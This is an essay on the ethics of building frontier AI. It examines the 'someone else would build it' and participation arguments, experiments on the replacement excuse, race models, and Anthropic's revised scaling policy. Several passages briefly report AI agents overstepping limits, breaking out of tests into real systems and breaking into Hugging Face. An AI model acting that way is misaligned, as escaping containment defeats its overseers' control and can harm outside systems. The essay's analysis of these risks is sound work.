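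The example also assumes that the rival's system is no more dangerous than the developer's. If the rival's system had more than about an 11.1% chance of killing everyone, abstaining would increase expected deaths, because 90% of 11.1% is 10%. That might be a good reason to build, but a developer that gives this reason is claiming to make a difference, so it can't also use the no-difference argument.

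Even if a rival is certain to build the system, it may do so later. Hinton kept working on neural networks through decades in which most researchers had little faith in them. Others were working on them too, so someone would probably have made the same advances without him, but perhaps years later. If a delay gave safety researchers time to cut the risk in the example from 10% to 9.9%, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, though people waiting for the benefits would be worse off.

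Developers also influence how their rivals behave. According to Financial Express' *The Godfather fears AI, leaves Google to speak freely about it*, Hinton was happy with how Google handled AI until Microsoft announced a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. That set off intense competition at Google. This is one man's view of one episode, but if he is right, Microsoft changed what Google did next, in addition to releasing a product that somebody else would have released.

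A refusal can influence people too. Glover points out that a scientist who takes the weapons job makes such work a little more respectable among his colleagues. The disappointed candidates will probably just complain about the shortage of posts, but if he turns the job down on principle, he may make others think, and he can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects sometimes reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each sale lowers confidence and leads to more selling.

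Glover admits that an obscure scientist would have little influence of this kind, but someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell could have a lot. Frontier developers are closer to Russell. Anthropic could presumably hire someone to do Jacob Coxon's old job, but The Tribune's *AI eye-opener* credits his resignation with intensifying a worldwide debate. A whole company stopping would attract far more attention. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* reports that Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first of Dario Amodei's three proposed steps for slowing the industry down. A company that goes first in the hope that others will follow must believe that its choices can affect them.

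### Replaceable workers and replaceable companies

The most careful defence of similar reasoning comes from advice about careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity. She would save ten lives a week, but the next applicant would save nine, so her taking the job saves only one more. If she instead earned $150,000 a year elsewhere and donated $100,000, she could pay for two charity workers who would otherwise not have been hired.

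MacAskill then applies this to jobs that do harm. If Sophie turns down a job at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it, and the company will emit the same amount of carbon dioxide. If she accepts the job and gives away much of her pay, the people she helps are better off and nobody is worse off. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and who deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

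But MacAskill doesn't think that being replaceable is enough to justify taking a harmful job. It shows at most that Sophie's work does no extra harm, and her donations give her the reason to take the job. A developer that keeps its profits has no such reason. MacAskill also refuses to defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp. He thinks other harmful jobs may be justified if taking the job leaves nobody worse off, or if the harm is an unintended side effect and the worker either does less of it than a replacement would or does far more good.

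Even for employees, the effects of replacement are hard to work out. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the person who replaces Sophie leaves another job for somebody else to fill, and so on down a chain. 80,000 Hours, which Todd and MacAskill founded to advise people on careers that do good, later became more cautious about replaceability. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) suggests that anyone who claims to have little impact because they are replaceable should have to explain why in detail, and that people who suit a job very well are probably not especially replaceable.

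The idea applies even less well to companies, because the number of companies at the frontier of AI isn't fixed. If Sophie takes an employer's only engineering vacancy, somebody else doesn't get it. But when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI kept working, so there was one more company trying to build advanced AI.

Donations may not make up for the harm either. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics cites a Wall Street veteran who thought that people in the industry that turned mortgages into securities could not undo the damage even if they gave away all the money they had ever made. Yet nearly all of them could have said that somebody else would have taken their job.

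### When every developer says it

The problem with judging each company only by the difference it makes is obvious when there are many companies. Suppose again that ten companies each have an independent 30% chance of building advanced AI, and that if at least one succeeds, there is a 10% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, no matter how many succeed.

- At least one of the ten succeeds with a probability of about 97%, so together they cause about 777 million expected deaths.
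- If one company drops out, the number falls by about 10 million.
- Ten such differences add up to about 97 million.

If each company is responsible only for the difference it makes, nobody is responsible for the other 680 million deaths. Dividing the total by ten would assign responsibility for all of them, but Parfit's example of the miners shows that a person's share of a result is a poor guide to what she should do. His claim about sets of acts handles the case better. The ten companies impose the risk together, and if nobody should impose that risk, each company acts wrongly by helping to impose it.

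The argument can also be circular. Suppose two companies would each gladly stop if the other did. Then neither would build regardless of what the other does. Each company's excuse is true only because the other is relying on the same one, and they could remove it by agreeing to stop.

The Tribune warns that this logic can turn a race into "a collective catastrophe". *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "strategic pressure does not confer moral permission". The essay gives little argument for this, but the example of the ten companies supplies one. If the excuse works for one company, it works for all ten, and together they could kill everyone on earth without any of them having done wrong.

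### Which duties would survive

Even if premise 1 were strictly true, and a rival would build the same system on the same day with the same results, some of a developer's duties would weaken much more than others.

Inevitability would weaken the duty not to build more than any other. The developer could no longer save any lives by abstaining, so people who judge an act only by the difference it makes would say the duty disappears. People who think that both shooters acted wrongly would say it remains as long as the system is too dangerous for anyone to build. Even they might hesitate to demand that a company ruin itself when its ruin would save nobody, but they could still expect it to seek an agreement under which all the companies would stop.

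A developer would still have a duty to take care even if someone else would have built the same system. It chooses how carefully to build, and no rival makes that choice for it. A driver who speeds past a school can't defend himself by saying that the next driver would have sped too. If rivals were releasing equally dangerous systems, one company's precautions might not prevent a catastrophe, but they could still prevent accidents that only its own system would cause. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and better containment at OpenAI could have stopped them, whatever other companies were building.

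The duty to warn might grow stronger, because people need more time to prepare for something they can't prevent. Hinton seems to see his own position this way. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports that he says in a documentary that he has a duty, because his reputation has made him a spokesman and he must make full use of that. He thinks others would have done his research without him, but few of them could now get the same attention for a warning. Developers are even harder to replace when the warning is about their own unreleased models.

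Developers would also still have to share their gains. If somebody finds a wallet and keeps it because the next passer-by would have kept it, he still has to give it back. The next passer-by would have owed the money only if he had taken it. Similarly, a company that trained its model on pirated novels owes the novelists something, even if a rival would have used the same files. Even if Premise 1 is true, this company made the profit. If a rival had built the system, the public might have been no better or worse off, but the profit would have gone to somebody else.

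The duty to repair harm would also remain. Open Casebook's *Charles A. Summers, Respondent, v. Harold W. Tice et al., Appellants* concerns two hunters who both fired at a quail in the direction of a third hunter, Charles Summers. Pellets hit him in the eye and lip, and nobody could prove whose gun they came from. In 1948 the Supreme Court of California held both men liable unless one of them could show that he had not caused the injury. A similar rule could help someone injured by an AI system if two developers had been careless and nobody could tell whose model caused the injury.

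An earlier case comes even closer to the no-difference argument. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire started by a locomotive joined another fire of unknown origin, and together they burned a man's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made the railway pay for all of it, though it accepted that a company might escape liability if the other fire had a natural cause such as lightning. A developer that describes advanced AI as unstoppable is treating its rivals like a natural fire, even though they are also companies, run by people who can decide to stop.

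## Experiments on the excuse that someone else would do it

Many people act on something like the no-difference argument, though hardly anyone accepts it from a hired killer. Someone who worries about the climate may buy a cheap plane ticket because another passenger would otherwise take the seat. Experimental economists call this the replacement excuse, and they have tested when people use it to justify a selfish act. Their results show when people find the excuse persuasive but don't establish whether it is sound.

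A good test compares people who face the same choice but differ in whether someone else could replace them. The best-known experiment in this field made a different comparison.

### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people a choice between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. Laboratories had bred the mice for research but found them unsuitable, and would have gassed them if not for the experiment. Other participants bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and if they agreed, a mouse died.

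*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports the results. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46.0%) took the money. Of the 36 sellers in the pairs, 26 (72.2%) were willing to accept €10 or less in at least one of ten rounds. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Bartling and colleagues noticed that the people who decided alone had chosen only once, while the pairs had ten chances to trade. So they ran an experiment in Zurich with 604 participants, who chose either once or over ten rounds, in a market or outside it. Taking the money came at the expense of a 60-franc donation, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Repetition made people more selfish, and the market added little or nothing. Among people who chose once, 41.2% of those outside the market and 41.8% of those in it would take 10 francs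 or less. Over ten rounds the figures were 69.4% and 74.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about the replacement excuse, because either person in a pair could save the mouse or the donation by refusing to trade, and nobody else could make the deal instead.

### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested the excuse more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mainly students. Alone, 124 of them decided whether to receive €10 and have one mouse killed. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. The members of a group chose at the same time, and anyone who chose killing received €10. If even one person did, all eight mice were killed, so refusing helped only if the other seven people refused too.

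Of those who decided alone, 46.0% chose killing, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). At least one person in every group took the money, so all the mice died. The figure for people who decided alone, 46.0% of 124, exactly matches the one from 2013, which suggests that the two papers share those participants. If so, they are not fully independent evidence.

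People in the groups greatly overestimated their own influence. About half of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that all seven others would refuse. If each of the others has a 58.6% chance of choosing killing, the true figure is 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%. Falk and colleagues therefore expect that more people would have chosen killing if they had judged the odds correctly. They estimate that about 14% of participants would have refused whatever they thought the others would do.

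People who thought their choice was less likely to matter chose killing more often. But they stated these beliefs after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to excuse the choice. Falk and colleagues checked for this in a second experiment, where people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Spectators with nothing to gain made predictions very similar to the participants', so self-deception probably explains little of the pattern.

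The charity experiment again found more selfishness in groups, and the effect grew when people made the choice a second time. In another version, group members chose one after another, and almost nobody refused the money after learning that someone had already taken it.

### Trading away measles vaccines

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (first issued by the Tinbergen Institute in 2020), tested the excuse in markets of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade gave one buyer and one seller some money to share, and cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades gave the pair more than the charity lost, but the last gave them only 20 cents in total.

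The main experiment had 381 participants in Amsterdam. Of these, 81 made all their decisions alone, and 100 took part in each of three kinds of market:

| Most trades one person could make | Share of possible trades made | People who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 32% |
| 15, the whole market | 99% | 83% |

In the first two markets, a person who refused to trade lowered the number of donations the group could cancel. In the third, anyone else could make the trade instead. When the people in that market decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

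Even among people who valued the donations more than most, 72% tried to make the 20-cent trades. So the 99% did not come from just a few ruthless traders, although a few could have produced it, since each could serve the whole market. In a follow-up, Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with middling views, so that no group contained an extreme trader, and these groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades.

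They also changed how many others people expected to trade. Before one of the later trades, they split another 200 participants into two groups. They showed one group an earlier session in which many people had tried to trade, and the other a session in which nobody had. People who saw the inactive session expected about 3.7 fewer of the other nine traders to take part. Among those whose turn came first, people who saw the inactive session were 26 percentage points less likely to try to trade.

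Ziegler and colleagues conclude that what they call the replacement logic is the main reason people behaved so selfishly in the unrestricted market. The belief experiment is their best evidence, because it shows that expectations affect behaviour and don't just correlate with it. But people may also have held back because they saw that nobody had traded and took this as a sign of what others thought was decent.

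The study's results for markets without replacement differ from those of Bartling and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues had people repeat the solitary decision as often as the market and still found a gap. About 59% of people deciding alone cancelled at least one donation for €1.50 or less, compared with 89% in the one-trade market. One possible reason for the different results is that the person deciding alone in Zurich, unlike in Amsterdam, had a silent partner who received the rest of the 20 francs. Taking the money therefore also helped someone else, which may have made it easier to take.

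### Flights, T-shirts and apples

In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) told people the excuse without otherwise changing the choice they faced. They surveyed 2,369 adults from a sample representative of the German population. Each person chose between a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a train for €110, between ordinary and organic T-shirts, and between apples from New Zealand and from Germany. The cheaper product always caused more carbon emissions. For a randomly chosen fifth of participants, the researchers carried out one of the choices, either paying out the money saved or donating to a climate charity.

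One group read that the flight would leave anyway and that somebody else might take the seat. Another read that the seat might stay empty, which Danzer and Holzmann call the waste excuse. They compared both with people who read neither statement:

- The replacement excuse raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points. It raised the share choosing the ordinary T-shirt by 5.4 points, though the evidence for this is weaker, and had no clear effect on the choice of apples.
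- The waste excuse raised the shares choosing the flight, the ordinary T-shirt and the New Zealand apples by 12.1, 11.5 and 7.9 points.

The excuses also changed what people believed about others. Those who read the replacement excuse gave a 3.7-point higher estimate of the share of people choosing the flight. The waste excuse raised that estimate by 6 points, which is odd, because a seat stays empty only if nobody else wants it. Danzer and Holzmann had predicted the opposite. They suggest people may have come to believe selfish choices were common because that belief made their own choice more acceptable.

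The effect on approval is harder to interpret. On a scale from −2 to 2, the replacement excuse raised people's ratings of how acceptable others would find the ordinary T-shirt and the New Zealand apples by about 0.2 each. But a third group, who read only neutral facts about the products, also gave higher ratings, by about 0.15 and 0.13, so the excuse may have contributed little. Approval and behaviour also didn't change together. People who read the replacement excuse chose the flight more often without rating it clearly more acceptable, and they rated the New Zealand apples more acceptable without clearly choosing them more often. The excuse therefore doesn't seem to work mainly by changing what people think others approve of.

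### Whether a clear norm helps

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran a series of experiments on people who could profit from a selfish act that somebody else might otherwise carry out. Their results were consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits the effect of the excuse. A 2017 version of the paper reported more firmly that people did not use the excuse when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but that without such a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if another person could step in. Given the more cautious wording in 2023, the finding is promising rather than settled.

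It also seems to conflict with the vaccine markets. Ziegler and colleagues asked their participants how most people would judge someone who cancelled a €1.50 donation to gain €1. On average, they answered that it was at least somewhat inappropriate. Participants from the unrestricted market had just made nearly every trade they could, yet their answers were no more lenient than those from the other two markets.

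The two results may be compatible. "Somewhat inappropriate" is mild disapproval, and participants might have followed a stronger norm. It may also matter whether people expect others to follow the norm. In the unrestricted market, participants disapproved of trading but correctly expected most of the others to trade. Participants traded less when Ziegler and colleagues led them to expect less trading.

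A better test would vary the norm and the number of possible replacements separately. Abellan, in *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, has designed a market that could vary the number of replacements. It has one, two or four potential buyers for a product that harms a bystander, and each later buyer gets the chance to buy only if the earlier ones refuse. Running it with and without a clear norm would show whether the norm still works when several people are waiting to buy.

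### From students to AI companies

Most participants were students, and the rest were consumers choosing products such as apples. Their choices were small and anonymous, and although some could bargain over money, they had no way to agree as a group to hold back. A frontier developer has billions of dollars at stake and investors who want a return, which could make the excuse more tempting. But it also has a reputation to protect, months to think, and only a few serious rivals, all of whom it can contact. Experiments with €10 choices can't show which of these differences matters more.

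Anecdotal evidence suggests that executives think this way too. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal huge losses at the American energy company Enron and went to prison for it. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

No experiment has tested frontier developers, so any lesson for them is an inference. The most likely lesson is that shared disapproval of racing won't stop it. Ziegler's traders disapproved of what they were doing, and several heads of AI companies say they would prefer a slower pace. A norm might work better if it were specific, such as a rule against releasing any model that fails a named safety test, and if each company could see that the others were following it. The charity experiment suggests that the first public breach would do the norm a lot of damage, since almost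 nobody held back after learning that someone else had taken the money.

After taking part in the markets that allowed several trades, people underestimated how much the other traders cared about the donations. A developer that sees its rivals racing could make the same mistake and conclude that none of them would stop even if the others did.

Ziegler and colleagues recommend limits on how much each trader can trade, because then nobody else can use what one trader gives up. They warn that a shared quota can have the opposite effect, since a rival can take whatever a more scrupulous trader leaves. For AI, this would favour limiting each company's computing power rather than the industry's total. But such limits would probably not be enough by themselves, since traders with individual limits still made more than three-quarters of the possible trades, including many in which the charity lost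 more than they gained.

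## Building it so that less careful people do not get there first

Some AI developers make a bolder claim than "it would have happened anyway". They say they build a dangerous technology because leaving it to others would be more dangerous. Participants in the experiments could not have made this claim, because taking the money could not save a mouse.

This is the participation argument. It shares the belief that advanced AI is coming whatever one developer does, but uses that belief to justify taking part:

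1. If this developer stays out, less careful developers will probably build advanced AI.
2. If it takes part, a catastrophe is less likely than if it stays out.
3. Taking part in building a dangerous technology is right when it makes a catastrophe less likely.
4. So this developer is right to take part.

A developer that uses the participation argument takes on duties by claiming that its choice changes a great deal, whereas one that says its choice changes nothing is asking people to expect less of it. If a man drives a bus because the only other volunteer is drunk, he has a duty to stay sober. Similarly, premise 2 holds only while the developer is careful.

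### Anthropic's calculated bet

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave and explains why it builds them. Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls building it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. Commercial success is part of the plan because it pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company more influence over laws and industry norms.

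The argument depends on that "if". Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, goes further and calls the arrival of powerful AI inevitable. He thinks the recipe for it is so simple that somebody was probably bound to find it once the transistor existed. He writes that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no way to enforce an agreement with them.

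He does see room for a slight slowdown. Democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them for a few years. They could then use their lead to build more carefully, while laws and industry standards governed the race between their own companies. Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even these measures.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as putting speed first, which means avoiding anything that slows your own side and trying to slow the other. Amodei's plan only partly fits this definition, because he accepts slowing the other side but wants to use the time gained for caution. The paper argues that racing is bad for a country even if it cares only about its own interests, and that the same arguments undermine the moral case for racing. A defender of participation can agree, but a company that needs to be at the frontier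 to have any influence will find it hard to stay there without racing.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that if the developer stays out, a rival will build advanced AI with probability q, and that the rival's system has a chance r of causing a catastrophe. If the developer takes part, it builds the system instead of the rival, with a risk of s. Taking part is then safer only if

s < q × r.

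If q is 90% and r is 10%, s must be below 9%. A developer whose system had a 9.5% risk would be more careful than its rival but should still stay out, because staying out leaves a 10% chance that nobody builds the system at all. In the earlier example, where the two systems were equally dangerous, that chance reduced expected deaths by 80 million. If the developer could cut its system's risk to 5%, taking part would reduce expected deaths from 720 million to 400 million.

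Nobody knows the real figures, and Hubinger's estimate does not include r or s. Each developer also has a motive to overrate its own safety and underrate everyone else's, so ten companies could each believe they are the most careful when at least nine of them are wrong.

The formula is also too kind to the developer, because it assumes that the rival stops. In fact, the leading companies are all still building, so the world faces the danger from every one of them. Suppose that the developer's entry changes the rival's figures to q′ and r′. When the risks are small, taking part is safer only if, roughly,

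s + q′r′ < qr.

With the same starting figures, three things might happen:

- The rival carries on as before. Its system still contributes a 9% risk, so the developer can only add to the danger. Even a perfectly safe system would just leave things as they were.
- The rival copies some of the developer's safety methods, and r′ falls to 8%. The rival now contributes 7.2%, so taking part is safer if s is below 1.8%.
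- The rival hurries to keep up. Its chance of success rises to 95% and its risk to 12%, which together come to 11.4%. Taking part has made a catastrophe more likely, however safe the developer's own system is.

A careful developer therefore also has to make its rivals safer, or build something that protects people from their systems, without provoking those rivals to go faster.

### What a new team does to a race

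*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

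The teams' enmity, e, measures how much they mind a rival winning. It ranges from 0, when they don't care who builds a safe AI, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth its safety level multiplied by e, because that is how much better it is than letting a rival succeed. But the team would also have won one race in n anyway, and those wins have become more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

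safety level = μ ÷ (e × n),

and if this comes to 1 or more, everybody chooses total safety.

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With three teams, each chooses 1/3, and the chance rises to 67%. If the two teams were only half as hostile (e = 0.5), they would both choose total safety.

All the teams in this model have the same motives, while the participation argument is about a newcomer that cares more about safety. If a third team joins the original two and always chooses total safety, while they stay at 1/2, it wins only one race in 24, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 48%. The newcomer would win more often if it took fewer precautions. But if it ends up behaving like the others, and they take fewer precautions in response, the chance of disaster is 67%, which is higher than if it had never joined.

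Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety, because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. In most cases, though, Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic instead added a team.

Knowing more can also be dangerous. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and by the same amount if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. So a developer that advertises how capable its models are may be intensifying the race. But secrecy makes trust harder to build.

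*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which danger alone slows nobody down, however great it is. The winner gains a large advantage while everyone shares the catastrophe, so the players go ahead as if the risk weren't there. Like the earlier model, this one shows what could happen under certain assumptions, not what AI companies will do. But it suggests that frightening the competitors won't be enough unless something also changes what they gain by winning.

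### What the argument asks of a developer

For the participation argument to hold, a developer has to meet five conditions:

- It is in fact safer than its rivals, by enough to pass the break-even test, and outsiders can check this.
- It doesn't speed up the race, because faster or more reckless rivals can cancel out whatever safety it adds.
- It tells the truth about the danger. Governments and rivals won't agree to slow down for a risk they have never heard of.
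- It says in advance when it would stop. Its own risk may grow with each more powerful model, and a company with a fortune at stake will always find reasons to think its bet is still good.
- It supports limits that bind everybody, itself included. Its reason for building is that nobody is stopping the others, so it mustn't help to keep that true.

Anthropic's record on these is mixed. It has a reputation for caution, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic and OpenAI both announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. These incidents are too little evidence to judge how safe either company is, but they don't show an obvious gap between the two.

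Whether Anthropic has sped up the race is harder to settle. Amodei writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document the scaling laws, the finding that AI gets predictably better with more computing power and training. From that finding, every rich company could see what to spend its money on. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about eight people who worked together at OpenAI before they founded, led or advised Anthropic. Most of them had worked directly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3. The post argues that no safety work at Anthropic has been important enough to make up for how much these people sped up the race. But its author thinks that nobody can keep such systems under enough control, and on that view hardly any safety work could be enough.

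However, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. If those frameworks made their models safer, Anthropic lowered the risk from its rivals, as the argument requires.

Anthropic does best on binding limits. It has supported state transparency laws, controls on chip exports and a federal power to block dangerous models. Amodei has also set himself the right standard on telling the truth, saying that the people closest to the technology must start by being honest about the situation. But the company's position on stopping has weakened.

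### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". This was close to what the participation argument requires, because the company had written down when it would stop, long before it had much to lose by stopping.

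Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, dropped the pledge. The company gave several reasons:

- **Its tests were inconclusive.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies, including a laboratory trial, were ambiguous too, and more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished.
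- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would lead to joint action, but Washington had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for a model is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.
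- **Pausing alone could backfire.** Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if careful developers paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The last reason repeats the participation argument, but it weakens one of the conditions that would make that argument credible. A pause would indeed make things worse if Anthropic's own risk were 8% and the world would face 9% without it. But a company that believed this could have replaced the old trigger with a better one, such as a promise to stop when outside reviewers judged that its presence no longer reduced the danger.

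Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report. These reports should help people judge how safe Anthropic is, but they don't specify when it would stop. The press reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If every developer followed that rule, none would pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead.

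One of Anthropic's board members wrote that the company would now respond flexibly instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The image is unfortunate because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, and the ropes were useful only because he couldn't undo them.

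thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now think such promises from AI companies are worthless. That goes a little far. Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it before its models reached the higher levels. It has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, with no rule forcing it to. But a delay that a company chooses tells outsiders little about what it would do if it badly wanted to go on. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

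Amodei has promised that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed in safe AI, but nobody else can check what he and his colleagues believe. The promise would be firmer if Anthropic named a test and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had failed it.

### George the chemist

Even if the arithmetic favours taking part, premise 3 may be wrong. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason to doubt it in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973).

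George has a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's work to support them strains the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and refuses. The older man says that the laboratory will carry on without him. He also knows that the next candidate has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. George's wife sees nothing especially wrong with the research.

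If only results matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and thought it worse that the answer seemed so obvious. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. If he must give up that opposition whenever someone else's zeal makes it useful to do so, his convictions hardly belong to him any more. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

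One can fairly ask what George's integrity is worth if the keener chemist invents a gas that kills thousands. Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion story, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 people. The captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots the other. Williams thought Jim probably should. The case for accepting is stronger because the captives are begging him to, whereas the people AI puts at risk have not asked Anthropic to build it.

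George's case also differs from Anthropic's in a way that weakens the company's argument. George would do good in the laboratory by working slowly, whereas Anthropic says it needs research on frontier models and commercial success to have influence, so it has to be good at the work it worries about. If George took the job to hold the work back, and then became the laboratory's most productive chemist because productive chemists get a say in policy, his friends might doubt that he was still acting on his original reason for taking the job.

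They might also wonder what had happened to George, who after ten years would have a pension, colleagues he liked and some pride in his results. A company's founders can lose their convictions in the same way George could, even though the company itself doesn't have convictions as he does. This is another reason to decide beforehand when to stop.

### When you helped to create the choice

George didn't set up the laboratory, so he didn't create the choice he faced. Suppose instead that a builder knocks out a supporting wall to finish a job cheaply, and the house starts to topple. If he can only let it fall on five people in the street or push it towards one person in the garden, he should push it. But he can't then tell the injured man that he only chose the lesser evil, because he created the choice himself.

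The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a guide for the states, treats such people similarly. It generally allows someone to break the law to prevent a greater harm. But someone who recklessly or negligently caused the situation can't use that defence against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence.

Some of Anthropic's founders are a little like the builder. They helped show that scaling works and helped build the models that persuaded others to try it. They can reply that somebody else would soon have noticed, and that many people helped start the race. Both points are reasonable, and they reduce the founders' share of the responsibility but don't eliminate it.

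People who helped create a bad choice aren't obliged to choose the worse option. If taking part really is safer now, the founders should take part. But they should do more than a latecomer to end the race, and accept a larger loss in doing so, because they are asking the public to accept a danger that they helped produce and now profit from.

Anthropic partly accepts this in its constitution for Claude. It says that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless. It also apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm, in case Claude can suffer. That is the right attitude for someone who claims to be choosing the lesser evil. But Anthropic lists competition among the conditions it has to work under, while adding to the competition that OpenAI and Google face.

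### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety. The thread had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

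Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Its staff must stay for six before any of their shares vest, so he left with none, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. That makes him easier to believe than most people in the industry, though he could be sincere and still be wrong, and four months is a short time to get to know a company.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* publishes Coxon's thread in Turkish. Coxon begins by warning that he expects AI systems will soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power. He says the people building them earnestly believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is not a marketing stunt. If anything, he says, executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible'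 AI race* quotes him as saying, "I hear the same people express fear privately".

He then asks why they go on building. He says many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in the risk. People at Anthropic understand it well, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. This belief is premise 1 of the participation argument, and Coxon thinks it has led the company into an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's chat channels. He argues that people would have to be extraordinarily confident they had no better option to accept the race and simply try to solve alignment faster.

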